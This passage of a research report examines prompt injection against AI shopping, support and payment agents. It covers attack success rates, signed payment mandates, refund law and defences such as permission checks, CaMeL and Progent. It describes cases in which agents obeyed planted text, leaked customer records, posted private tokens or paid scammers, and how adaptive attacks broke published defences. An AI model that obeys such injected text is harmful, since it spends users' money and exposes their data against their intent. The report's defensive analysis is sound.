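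The 63% is the attacker's chance of finding at least one victim. If 100 shoppers each send an agent to the page once, each shopper's risk is 1%. A shopper's risk reaches 63% only if their agent visits 100 such pages.

The formula also shows that a perfect score doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If Claude Opus made 684 independent trips, a model with a true failure rate of 0.4% would have had about a 6% chance of never buying the fake deal over that many trips. Over a million trips, the same model would buy it about 4,000 times.

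### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts influence one another or share a cause, so the 63% can be wrong in either direction. Many shoppers use the same agent, and a page that fools it once may fool it nearly every time. In an extreme case, 1% of planted pages would always fool a particular agent and the rest never would. The average success rate would still be 1%, but an attacker who showed a single page to 100 shoppers who use that agent would have a 1% chance of getting all 100 and would otherwise get none.

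Real agents probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Comet bought from the same fake shop on some runs and refused on others, which suggests that chance plays a large part. In the simulated market, however, injections often captured all of the weaker models' payments.

Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. When Jiang and colleagues allowed more steps in their office tests, the success rate of planted messages against GPT-4o rose from zero to about 80% within five steps. The formula would underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who improves this way.

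Defenders also adapt. A shop can delete a malicious review, a browser can block a page, and a developer can retrain a model after someone reports an attack. The thousandth attempt might then have almost no chance of succeeding, so a success rate calculated from the first few attempts would be too high.

### From a success rate to a loss

The benchmarks measure what happens after an agent encounters an attack. A shopper loses money only if they also use an agent that can pay, the agent encounters an attack, and the payment goes through without the shopper, the shop or the bank stopping or refunding it. The researchers set up the first two conditions but largely left out the third.

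As a rough estimate, if agents made a million purchases and read 20 web pages for each, they would encounter about 160 injections, based on the rate of about eight per million pages that Khodayari and colleagues found. If half succeeded, roughly in line with StakeBench, the attacks would affect at most 80 purchases, or 0.008%. Hardly any of those would involve theft, because most of the injections in that survey were meant to disrupt AI systems or keep them away.

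The calculation could also be far too optimistic, because agents don't visit pages at random. The scammers behind the fake software licence filled their site with search terms to attract agents, and a planted review on a popular product could reach many shoppers through an honest shop. The result depends at least as much on how often agents encounter an attack, which is much harder to measure, as on how often they obey it.

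For now, little money is at stake. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier. If attackers had diverted 1% of the agents' orders, which nothing suggests they did, the loss would have been $200,000, about as much as one attacker took from Grok's wallet in a single transfer.

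Success rates also count every successful attack equally. In StakeBench, an agent that buys a similar but wrong pair of headphones is scored the same as one that reveals a shopper's payment details, though the second mistake could cost far more. Stripe has counted orders placed by agents, so it can evidently identify them. If it also published dispute rates for those orders and for other orders, comparing them would give better evidence of real losses than any of these benchmarks.

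## Signed payment mandates and who bears the loss

When a shopper disputes a purchase that an agent made, the bank has to work out what the shopper agreed to. Google and the card networks have developed signed records to help with this. These can prove that a shopper approved a particular cart, but an attacker can influence the agent before there is anything to sign. Who gets a refund is harder to predict, because legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union wrote their main payment rules with human buyers in mind.

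### From a request to a payment

In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that lets agents, shops and payment companies exchange proof of what a shopper approved. The proof consists of three mandates, covering the shopper's intent, the cart and the payment. Ifrim reports that about 60 financial and e-commerce companies support the protocol.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes how this works when the shopper is present throughout. Suppose someone wants basketball shoes to wear outdoors. The shopping agent asks about size, brand and other preferences, writes an intent mandate and gets the shopper to approve it. The merchant's agent then returns matching products, and the shopping agent ranks them.

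Once a pair is chosen, a credentials provider, which works like a digital wallet, supplies the delivery and payment details. The merchant's agent calculates the final price with tax and shipping. These details make up the cart mandate, which the shopper reviews and signs. The shopper also signs a payment mandate, and the merchant's payment processor checks the signature before starting the transfer.

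Google also designed AP2 for purchases that the shopper doesn't watch, such as buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. For these purchases, the shopper signs the intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent completes the purchase alone.

### What the signature proves

Software creates a mandate's digital signature from the mandate's exact contents and a secret key, which the shopper's phone might store. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a dishonest shop later raised the price in the mandate from $90 to $190, the check would fail.

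A valid signature on a cart is therefore strong evidence that someone with the shopper's key approved those goods at that price, but it doesn't prove that the shopper read the screen carefully or that the agent had good reasons for choosing the shoes. Mastercard, which has developed a similar record, acknowledges that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent".

The signature proves less when the shopper is away, because they have approved only the conditions. If they set a limit of $120, the agent could buy the worst pair in the shop for $119 and stay within the mandate.

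A mandate also can't help with a purchase made outside the protocol. Guardio's fake Walmart shop took card details through an ordinary checkout form, so there was no mandate to check.

### A product description that changed the ranking

Debi and colleagues built their own version of the AP2 process, with separate agents for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credentials provider. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used invented data. The shopper made the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial.

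In the first attack, a dishonest seller planted instructions in a product description but had no access to signatures or payment details. The seller's product ranked first in all ten trials with the planted text. In ten trials without it, the agent produced sensible rankings, apart from a minor malfunction in one.

In six of those trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences, such as the brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is less certain that the planted text caused the ranking. Debi and colleagues report that the mandates remained cryptographically valid throughout. AP2 would therefore have accurately recorded an order for the wrong shoes.

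All ten trials succeeded, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as about 70%. The test also covered only one request and one model from 2025. The researchers measured which product came first, not which one the shopper bought. A shopper who had asked for a particular brand might have noticed the wrong one in the cart, but would have had less reason to object in the four unclear trials.

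The researchers built the system themselves, so this counts as a demonstration on a replica. A commercial agent might filter product descriptions or rank products differently. But the main finding is plausible, because planted text in StakeBench also succeeded in most runs when it promoted a product in the category the shopper had asked for.

In the second attack, a direct injection, a malicious user asked for other customers' details and received some in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. In one typical failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else and retrieved that person's data without checking again.

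This is largely a missing permission check, and it is better evidence about the researchers' credentials agent than about AP2's signatures. Debi and colleagues recommend checking data access outside the language model and adding injection detectors, but they tested neither.

They call the gap between a valid mandate and a good decision a "fundamental limitation" of such payment systems. That is a fair warning to anyone who expects a signature to make an agent's choice trustworthy. It is a weaker criticism of AP2 itself, because Google designed it to establish authorisation, authenticity and accountability.

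### The card networks and the Universal Commerce Protocol

Several other schemes cover different parts of the same purchase.

| Scheme | Developer | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google | Let agents communicate with shops' systems |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Let agents select and buy products through a shop's systems |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Help shops recognise approved agents |
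| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Let approved agents pay by card |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | Record what the shopper authorised |

Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. It is compatible with AP2, so a shop could use the protocol to take an order and AP2 to prove that the shopper approved it. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is the closest equivalent to AP2's mandates. Mastercard says in *Verifiable Intent* that the system can help settle disputes while revealing only the transaction details that each party needs.

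Mastercard and Visa also use tokens, which replace the real card number. A token can be specific to one agent, which would make a stolen one harder to use elsewhere. The shopper could still lose the money from the original purchase. In June, several months before OpenAI announced its wallet, Visa agreed to support such payments in OpenAI's products (Pizzolato, 2026, *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*).

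The schemes have not merged into one standard. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International proposed shared "Know-Your-Agent" principles for registering and identifying agents, but Electronic Payments International reports that each company would still decide for itself which agents to accept. EMVCo, a card standards body, published a draft framework the same month. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes it as a basis for possible specifications rather than final rules.

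Identifying the agent would help a shop block impostors, but it wouldn't show whether someone had manipulated a genuine agent.

### Hypothetical fraud against retailers

*The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, published by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, describes two hypothetical ways criminals might abuse the Universal Commerce Protocol, one involving gift cards and the other returns. The writers drew on their retail experience and used language models to help create the scenarios. They report no tests and no victims.

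The article does raise a useful question about who bears the loss. In the gift card scenario, the shopper pays first, but the retailer may then have to refund the money and could lose the customer. In the returns scenario, the retailer loses money directly. The gift card scenario also assumes a badly designed approval screen, and a signature is poor evidence of what a shopper meant to approve if the screen was unclear.

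### Whether the customer authorised the payment

A customer whose agent paid a fake shop can argue either that they never authorised the payment or that they paid for goods that never arrived. The second argument will often be stronger, because it doesn't depend on who chose the shop. How much it helps the customer depends on the payment method.

| Payment | Customer's usual liability if it was unauthorised | Main remedy if it was authorised but nothing arrived |
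|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Up to $50 | Dispute it as a billing error |
| US debit card | $50 after a prompt report of a lost or stolen card, more after a late one | Ask the bank for a chargeback |
| UK credit card | Up to £35 | Claim from the card issuer if the item cost over £100 and no more than £30,000 |
| UK bank transfer | Up to £35 | Claim up to £85,000 as a fraud victim |
| EU card | Up to €50 | Ask the bank for a chargeback |

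A chargeback reverses a payment under the card network's rules, which bind banks and merchants by contract. Customers can generally request one when goods don't arrive, including for UK purchases too cheap for a claim against the card issuer. A fake shop may steal the card details and use them again. The customer has a much stronger argument that those later payments were unauthorised, since the agent did not make them.

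In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and many bank transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by "a person other than the consumer" without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. A "person" can be a human being or an organisation, but an AI agent is neither, and the definition doesn't mention software acting on a consumer's behalf.

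The definition also excludes transfers by a person the customer gave the card or other means of access to, unless the customer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. A bank could argue by analogy that a customer who gave card details to an agent accepted responsibility for its purchases. The customer could reply that they authorised a purchase from Walmart, not from an impostor, and the definition's wording doesn't settle the dispute.

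The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, expects agent payments to expose more gaps in the Act. According to Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce*, the association warns in its paper that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". That reading favors the association's members, who might otherwise have to pay, but the exclusion makes it plausible.

Kelvin Chen, the association's head of policy and a co-author of the paper, discussed the same problem in an interview with Backbase, a banking software company. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026) concludes that nobody has a clear answer yet and that the gap "sits with the bank, not the customer". This and the paper could both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because the customer may be legally responsible for the loss while the bank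 has to handle the complaint and may choose to pay rather than lose the customer.

Credit cards offer stronger protection. Under Regulation Z, a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed is a billing error, which the customer can dispute in writing within 60 days of the statement. The customer can do this even if they authorised the purchase, so the agent's role should matter much less.

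**United Kingdom and European Union.** The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 implemented the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and their consent rules are still similar. Under both, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. A record that someone used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

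That rule could help a customer whose agent used a saved card without asking. A signed cart mandate would greatly weaken that customer's case, because it is much stronger evidence of consent than a card number. So although the mandate protects a shopper from an altered price, it could count against them if their agent misjudged the seller.

Customers can also lose their protection if they are grossly negligent with their security details. Neither text specifies whether giving those details to an agent counts as negligence. The answer may depend on the bank's terms and on whether the bank encouraged customers to use agents.

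The UK has separate rules for people tricked into sending a bank transfer. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* notes that banks have had to reimburse such victims up to £85,000 since October 2024. The rules cover fraudsters who deceive a consumer, so if a fake shop deceived only the consumer's agent, a bank might argue that they don't apply.

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* shows that British authorities have not resolved the question. In January, a parliamentary committee called for the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to issue comprehensive guidance on AI and consumer protection. The FCA's long-term study of AI in retail finance, the Mills Review, followed in July, according to KPMG's *Bringing customers with you*.

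Part of the difficulty is technical. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, points out that payment systems always produce the same result from the same input, and that fraud controls and legal certainty rely on this. An agent may choose differently each time, so a customer who repeats the original request to show what went wrong may get a good purchase instead.

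### When the goods arrive

A customer has a weaker claim if planted text leads the agent to an inferior product from a real shop. The customer approved the cart, the shop delivered what it described, and the payment was authorised by any ordinary standard. Refund rules for fraud and non-delivery were not designed for this loss. It may also be too small for anyone to notice.

The right to return goods may be more useful. Shoppers in the UK and EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that anyone manipulated the agent. The United States has no general federal right to cancel online purchases, so American shoppers depend mainly on the shop's returns policy.

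Customers can blame an agent for a purchase they simply regret, and signed mandates would help an honest retailer contest such claims. Retailers therefore have a clearer reason than shoppers to want signed mandates.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026 Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks supported shopping by agents in principle but warned that the technology was advancing faster than consumer protection. They wrote that consumers "are not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to contact when something goes wrong, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

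The banks objected to agents that ask for customers' card details and type them into websites, which is close to what Comet did with a saved card at the fake Walmart. They also worried that agents might steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. That risk is real because refunds depend so much on the payment method, but the banks also earn money when customers use their cards.

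The report also warned of criminals impersonating agents or sellers and of a surge in chargebacks against merchants, according to *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026). It set out five principles: transparency, security, privacy, consumer choice and compatibility between platforms. The press accounts give no figures for losses, so the report is better evidence of what banks fear than of fraud that has already happened.

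One of the banks' proposals would record more than a signed cart does. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment. In the basketball shoe test, such a record could have shown that the chosen product did not match the requested brand. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the product descriptions the agent had read.

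The banks also want developers to be more open about how agents make decisions. This could help if it means keeping a record of the pages an agent read and the actions it took. The agent's own explanation would be less useful.

### Replies and promises to pay

AI developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the banks' report. Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had released their own products for managing the risks of agents by the week before the banks published. The day after the banks published, Pizzolato (2026) wrote in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment and financial technology companies were going ahead without waiting for the banks' standards.

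The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, wants something close to what the banks proposed. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, calls in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) for cryptographic proof that a human authorised an agent and set limits on what it could do. Such proof would help establish whether a customer gave permission, but not who should pay when an authorised agent chooses a fake shop.

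American Express has made the clearest promise to cover losses. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* reports that when the company launched a kit for developers of shopping agents in 2026, it committed to covering erroneous purchases. In American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*, a company representative describes this as "standing behind the agents". American Express can promise this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it runs its network and also issues many of its own cards, while they rely on banks to deal with cardholders.

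The value of the promise depends on what counts as an error. An agent that orders two pairs of shoes instead of one has plainly made an error, but it is less clear whether buying the right watch from a fake shop counts as one. Keeping the promise probably costs little for now. According to an industry expert quoted by Payments Dive, agents mostly make repeat and low-value purchases, mainly from large retailers, and pay for subscriptions and bills.

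## What the vulnerable deployments shared, and which defences fit

The table compares eleven of the main cases. "Authority" means the permissions the agent acted with, which often belonged to someone with far more access than the person who wrote the injected text.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Where the agent met it | Whose authority it used | What it could do | Outcome | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
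| Instagram takeovers | Attackers | Support chat | Meta's | Start a password reset | Up to 20,225 people affected | Incident |
| Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent | Researchers | Email inbox | The company's | Search customer records, send email | Emailed out test records | Demonstration on a replica |
| ForcedLeak | Researchers | Public lead form | An employee's | Search customer records, request images | Sent test records to an outside server | Demonstration on a live product |
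| Supabase and Cursor | Researchers | Support ticket | A developer's | Read and write the whole database | Posted private tokens in the ticket | Demonstration on a live product |
| ServiceNow | A researcher | Support ticket | An administrator's | Read and change records | Copied a restricted ticket | Demonstration on a live product |
| bunq | Researchers | Description of a bank transfer | The customer's | Read transactions, answer questions | Showed a phishing message | Probably a demonstration on a live product |
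| Chevrolet chatbot | A prankster | Sales chat | The dealership's | Send messages | Agreed to a $1 price, but no sale followed | Demonstration on a live product |
| Wall Street Journal shop | Journalists | Workplace chat | The shop's | Set prices, request or place orders | Lost more than $1,000 | Demonstration on a live product |
| Fake Walmart | Researchers | Web page | The shopper's | Fill in forms, use a saved card | Bought a watch on some runs | Demonstration on a live product |
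| $3 licence page | Scammers | Web page | The user's | Browse and pay | Four of 26 models paid in a test | Live payload, then a simulation |
| Grok's wallet | An attacker | Posts on X | The wallet owner's | Transfer cryptocurrency | $150,000–200,000 taken, most of it returned | Incident |

The Chevrolet customer and the journalists were not security researchers, but both cases count as demonstrations because they involved working agents. In ForcedLeak and the two ticket cases, researchers used working products with data they had set up themselves. Only two of the eleven cases are incidents, and the Instagram takeovers resulted mainly from a missing check. The fake Walmart case involved no injection.

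### Four recurring conditions

Most of these agents accepted text from outsiders, had broader permissions than the task required, acted without an effective independent check, and had some way to pass data or money to the attacker. ForcedLeak involved all four. Anyone could fill in the form, the agent could search the CRM for other leads, nobody had to approve the request it sent, and the data could leave through an expired web address.

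The harm was usually much smaller when a deployment lacked one of these conditions. The Chevrolet chatbot could not sell anything. At another of Andon Labs' shops, a person had to make the final purchase of the $5 MacBooks. bunq's assistant had no known way to pay a stranger.

Two of the agents were less open to outsiders. The attacker needed an account on the ServiceNow system, and only Journal staff could write to the newspaper's shop agent. Both attacks still worked, so restricting who can write to an agent is not enough if the agent can do a lot of damage.

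The route by which data leaves a system can be hard to spot. In the Supabase test it was the ticket itself, and in Zenity's test on Salesforce's Einstein it was emails that employees sent later.

The cases can't show how much each condition adds to the risk, because researchers publish attacks that worked and nobody keeps a list of deployments that resisted attack. The near misses are better evidence because the attacker persuaded the agent but gained nothing.

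Support and shopping agents can't avoid reading untrusted content, so the most dependable defences limit what the agent can do afterwards.

### Limiting permissions, tools and spending

A permission check outside the model blocks any tool call the requester isn't authorised to make, but only if it runs on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical support-ticket agent that keeps relying on permissions approved at start-up. When an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent uses those permissions to reach account functions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

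The check also needs to use the right person's permissions. David C favours a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text drops to that person's privileges. Under that rule, ServiceNow's agents would have lost the administrator's rights when they read the ticket, and Cursor could not have read the private tokens.

The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The effect would be small for an agent that answers one customer's question about their own order, because it needs few rights that the customer lacks. But an agent that compares a hundred customers' tickets for an engineer would lose most of its usefulness.

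Narrow tools leave out dangerous options instead of checking for them. But the builder has to anticipate how a tool could be misused, and can easily miss something. Tenable's travel agent, for example, could run its single-booking tool repeatedly.

Spending and refund limits cap the loss when the other defences fail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent with a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to that worker, so software limits how much each customer can receive. A limit would probably not have stopped the $3 licence payment. A list of approved sellers would have blocked that payment and the purchase from the fake Walmart shop, but it would not stop a planted review from leading the agent to a worse product in an honest shop. A signed mandate can record such limits, but software still has to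 enforce them.

The equivalent defence for data is to check it before it leaves the system. OpenAI says ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url, designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI also says, without giving figures, that most attacks of this type fail earlier because the model refuses.

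### Asking the user

Asking for confirmation lets a person stop an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent in its Atlas browser should ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Turning such prompts off can make other flaws more severe. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that let other browser extensions make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email. Manifold Security found the flaw and rated it high severity by default, and critical if the user had told Claude to act without asking.

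The usual objection to requiring user confirmation is that people who have to confirm everything gain little from automation and soon stop reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful person can miss an attack if the agent has hidden private data in an otherwise normal-looking email. They also note that actions are fairly easy to review on a computer screen but much harder to review through a voice assistant.

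The answer is to ask for approval less often and to decide in advance which actions need it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed, and requiring approval where a mistake could do serious harm. They say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This matters for prompt injection because an attacker who can persuade an agent to make a payment can probably also persuade it that the payment needs no approval.

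The reply is convincing for shopping, because a person makes few purchases a day and a payment to an unfamiliar seller is easy to describe on one screen. It is less convincing for a support desk that issues hundreds of refunds, because employees would soon approve them by habit. Automatic limits suit that job better, with a person reviewing only the refunds that exceed them.

### Filters and training

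Filters and training address the open input itself. OpenAI says filters usually miss the most developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and filters often lack the necessary context. David C warns especially against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. bunq's filter had this problem with a payment description that looked ordinary on its own.

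Training teaches the model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises its text and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one, an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. Because the attacking model has access to the agent's private reasoning and outsiders don't, it may find weaknesses before criminals do. OpenAI did not publish how much this training reduced the attack success rate.

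Later tests support the earlier suspicion that good scores against known attacks can mislead. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve published defences based on filters, prompts or training. The original papers reported attack success near zero for most of them. When attackers could adapt their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

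Filters and training are still worth having, because they stop careless attackers and make others work harder. They can also produce warnings. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an injection. But neither filters nor training justifies giving an agent permissions that would be dangerous if an injection got through.

### Separating the reader from the tools

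Some designs assume that planted text will fool the model, so they limit the resulting harm. In the 2025 paper on design patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" uses a furniture retailer's chatbot as its customer-service example. A simple protection is a classifier that rejects messages unrelated to furniture, but a customer can get around it by combining a furniture question with an unrelated request. The stricter "action-selector" design limits the model to a fixed menu of actions, such as retrieving a link to the last order or referring the customer to the page for changing a password. The model never reads the result of an action,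 so text in the result can't redirect it. However, the chatbot would wrongly reject honest requests that nobody had anticipated.

This design alone would not have fixed Meta's recovery tool. "Reset the password" could have been a legitimate item on the menu, and the software behind it would still have skipped comparing the email addresses.

Another design, "context minimisation", deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The system then removes the customer's message, and the model writes the answer from the query and its results. This would probably have prevented the $1 offer at the Chevrolet dealership, provided the query had no free-text field that could carry the demand. The reply may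 seem less attentive, because the model cannot see how the customer phrased the question.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that uses product reviews to summarise the advantages and drawbacks of products such as toasters. If one model reads all the reviews together, a planted review of one toaster can change what it writes about the others. Asking the model to cite reviews for each claim helps only partly, since the citations wouldn't show that a planted review had made it omit a competitor.

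A safer design, called "map-reduce", gives each review to a separate model that has no tools and can only fill in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A final step combines the answers and recommends the products that did best. This design would block attacks in which one seller's text discredits a competitor. A malicious review could still get its own product marked as good in every category, but so could an ordinary fake review. The drawback is that someone has to choose categories that matter to the buyer, though a model can suggest them before it sees any reviews.

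Several of the patterns protect the choice of actions better than their contents. In "plan-then-execute", the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, text in a calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change the contents of the first. Similarly, a shopping agent's plan to buy one pair of headphones prevents a second purchase, but a planted review might still influence which pair it buys.

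### Passing numbers instead of text

The product-review design recommends products but doesn't buy them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that does make purchases. One model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. It can pass the acting model only numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance, none of which can hold an attacker's instruction.

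The shopping agent's reading model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The acting model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. Using medians also makes the agent hard to sway with a single fake review, although someone who wrote most of a product's reviews could still control the medians.

The researchers tested the agent on 500 shopping requests in WebShop, an artificial shop with about 1.2 million products. They added generated reviews to the shop, then planted text in one review of the product the agent should have bought, to steer the agent away from it. They also tried the method on agents that schedule meetings and repair software.

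| Agent | Attack success without the defence, then with it | Tasks completed without the defence, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7%, then 0% | 21.8%, then 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling | 63.0%, then 0% | 90.0%, then 91.0% |
| Software repair | 98.9%, then 0% | 68.3%, then 45.0% |

The defended shopping agent completed three more requests out of 500 than the undefended one, so the defence had no measurable effect on its usefulness, though both versions failed at more than three-quarters of the requests. The defence made the repair agent about a third less useful, because a bug report's explanation is hard to reduce to numbers and categories.

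The 0% for shopping covers only reviews. The acting model still read the rest of the product page, including the description, so a seller who planted text there, as in Debi and colleagues' basketball shoe test, would have bypassed the protection. A designer could convert descriptions too, turning a price into a number and a colour into a choice from a list. Jacob and colleagues did not test how well an agent would shop with so little information.

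They also acknowledge that the method doesn't stop deception, since a dishonest review can still earn a high score without containing any instruction. Designing the fields for each new job also takes work, and the ones for software repair needed considerable testing.

### What later tests found

Research in 2026 is less clear-cut. Much of it concerns CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. In CaMeL, one model writes a short program using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text when the program needs it. Software runs the program, labels every piece of data with its origin and who may see it, and checks those labels before each tool call.

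On AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was built to stop succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) concludes that CaMeL is much more secure than simpler defences and only modestly less useful, and extends it to systems in which several agents work together. Systems like ServiceNow's, whose agents passed a task from one to another, need that extension.

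CaMeL did much worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with a set of shopping tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites results in which CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks with any model tested. This may be due more to poor preparation than to CaMeL's design, because CaMeL needs detailed rules written for each set of tools. But a shop or bank using CaMeL would also have to write those rules.

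The tasks themselves are part of the difficulty. In some of the tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), the text an agent finds along the way contains instructions it legitimately needs. *AgentDyn* found that nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggled. *AutoDojo* classes only eight of the 20 shopping tasks as fully specified by the user. In most of the others, the agent has to work out some detail itself, which gives untrusted text a chance to influence it.

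Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested a lighter defence called Progent, which leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a set of rules. They used a small open model and eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and ran the study three times.

| Setting | Attack success without Progent, then with it | Tasks completed under attack without Progent, then with it |
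|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0%, then 1.9% | 31.9%, then 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3%, then 10.8% | 47.5%, then 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0%, then 0% | 56.3%, then 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8%, then 4.2% | 45.2%, then 27.1% |

In banking, the setting closest to the payment cases, the rules stopped most attacks without reducing the agent's usefulness. In the email and calendar setting, the rules halved the agent's usefulness and prevented no attacks, because none had worked even without them. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. A company should therefore test such a defence on its own tasks before deciding whether it is worth using.

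The researchers then attacked Progent's weakest part, the language model that writes its rules, and succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that their attack may have been weak, and they did not test one that uses only actions the rules allow.

*INFUSE* (2026) found almost the opposite in its tests of agents that run computer commands. A defence modelled on CaMeL barely changed attack success, and Progent reduced usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. Of these added defences, only Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, clearly improved security. The paper limits its conclusions about CaMeL and Progent to its own adaptations, which did not include the full CaMeL system. Nasr and colleagues also broke Meta SecAlign, with an attack success rate of 96%, so its advantage might not hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

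Other researchers have tried to make separation less rigid. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) split a personal agent, OpenClaw, so that one agent did the reading and another held the dangerous tools. That alone improved security 323-fold, and also making the reader write its summaries in a fixed format reduced attack success to zero. Planted content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. The acting agent didn't obey it in these tests, but a different injection might still work despite the fixed format.

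In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed data types with short written hints. One agent reads everything and suggests the next step, and another, which never sees the untrusted text, decides what to do. This needs much less custom design, and they report that it prevented attacks while remaining highly useful. The design relies on the observation that injections need to be long to fool the newest models, so it offers no guarantee. A shopping agent would receive many hints in one session, and Jiang and colleagues found that a series of mild messages could steer some models that ignored a single command. Hu and colleagues add a filter that checks each hint, but it might pass hints that look harmless individually.

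### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C reached a similar conclusion and advised against using language models where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The best evidence for this view is that defences have been broken before and that attacks succeed more often when repeated. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with a hundred.

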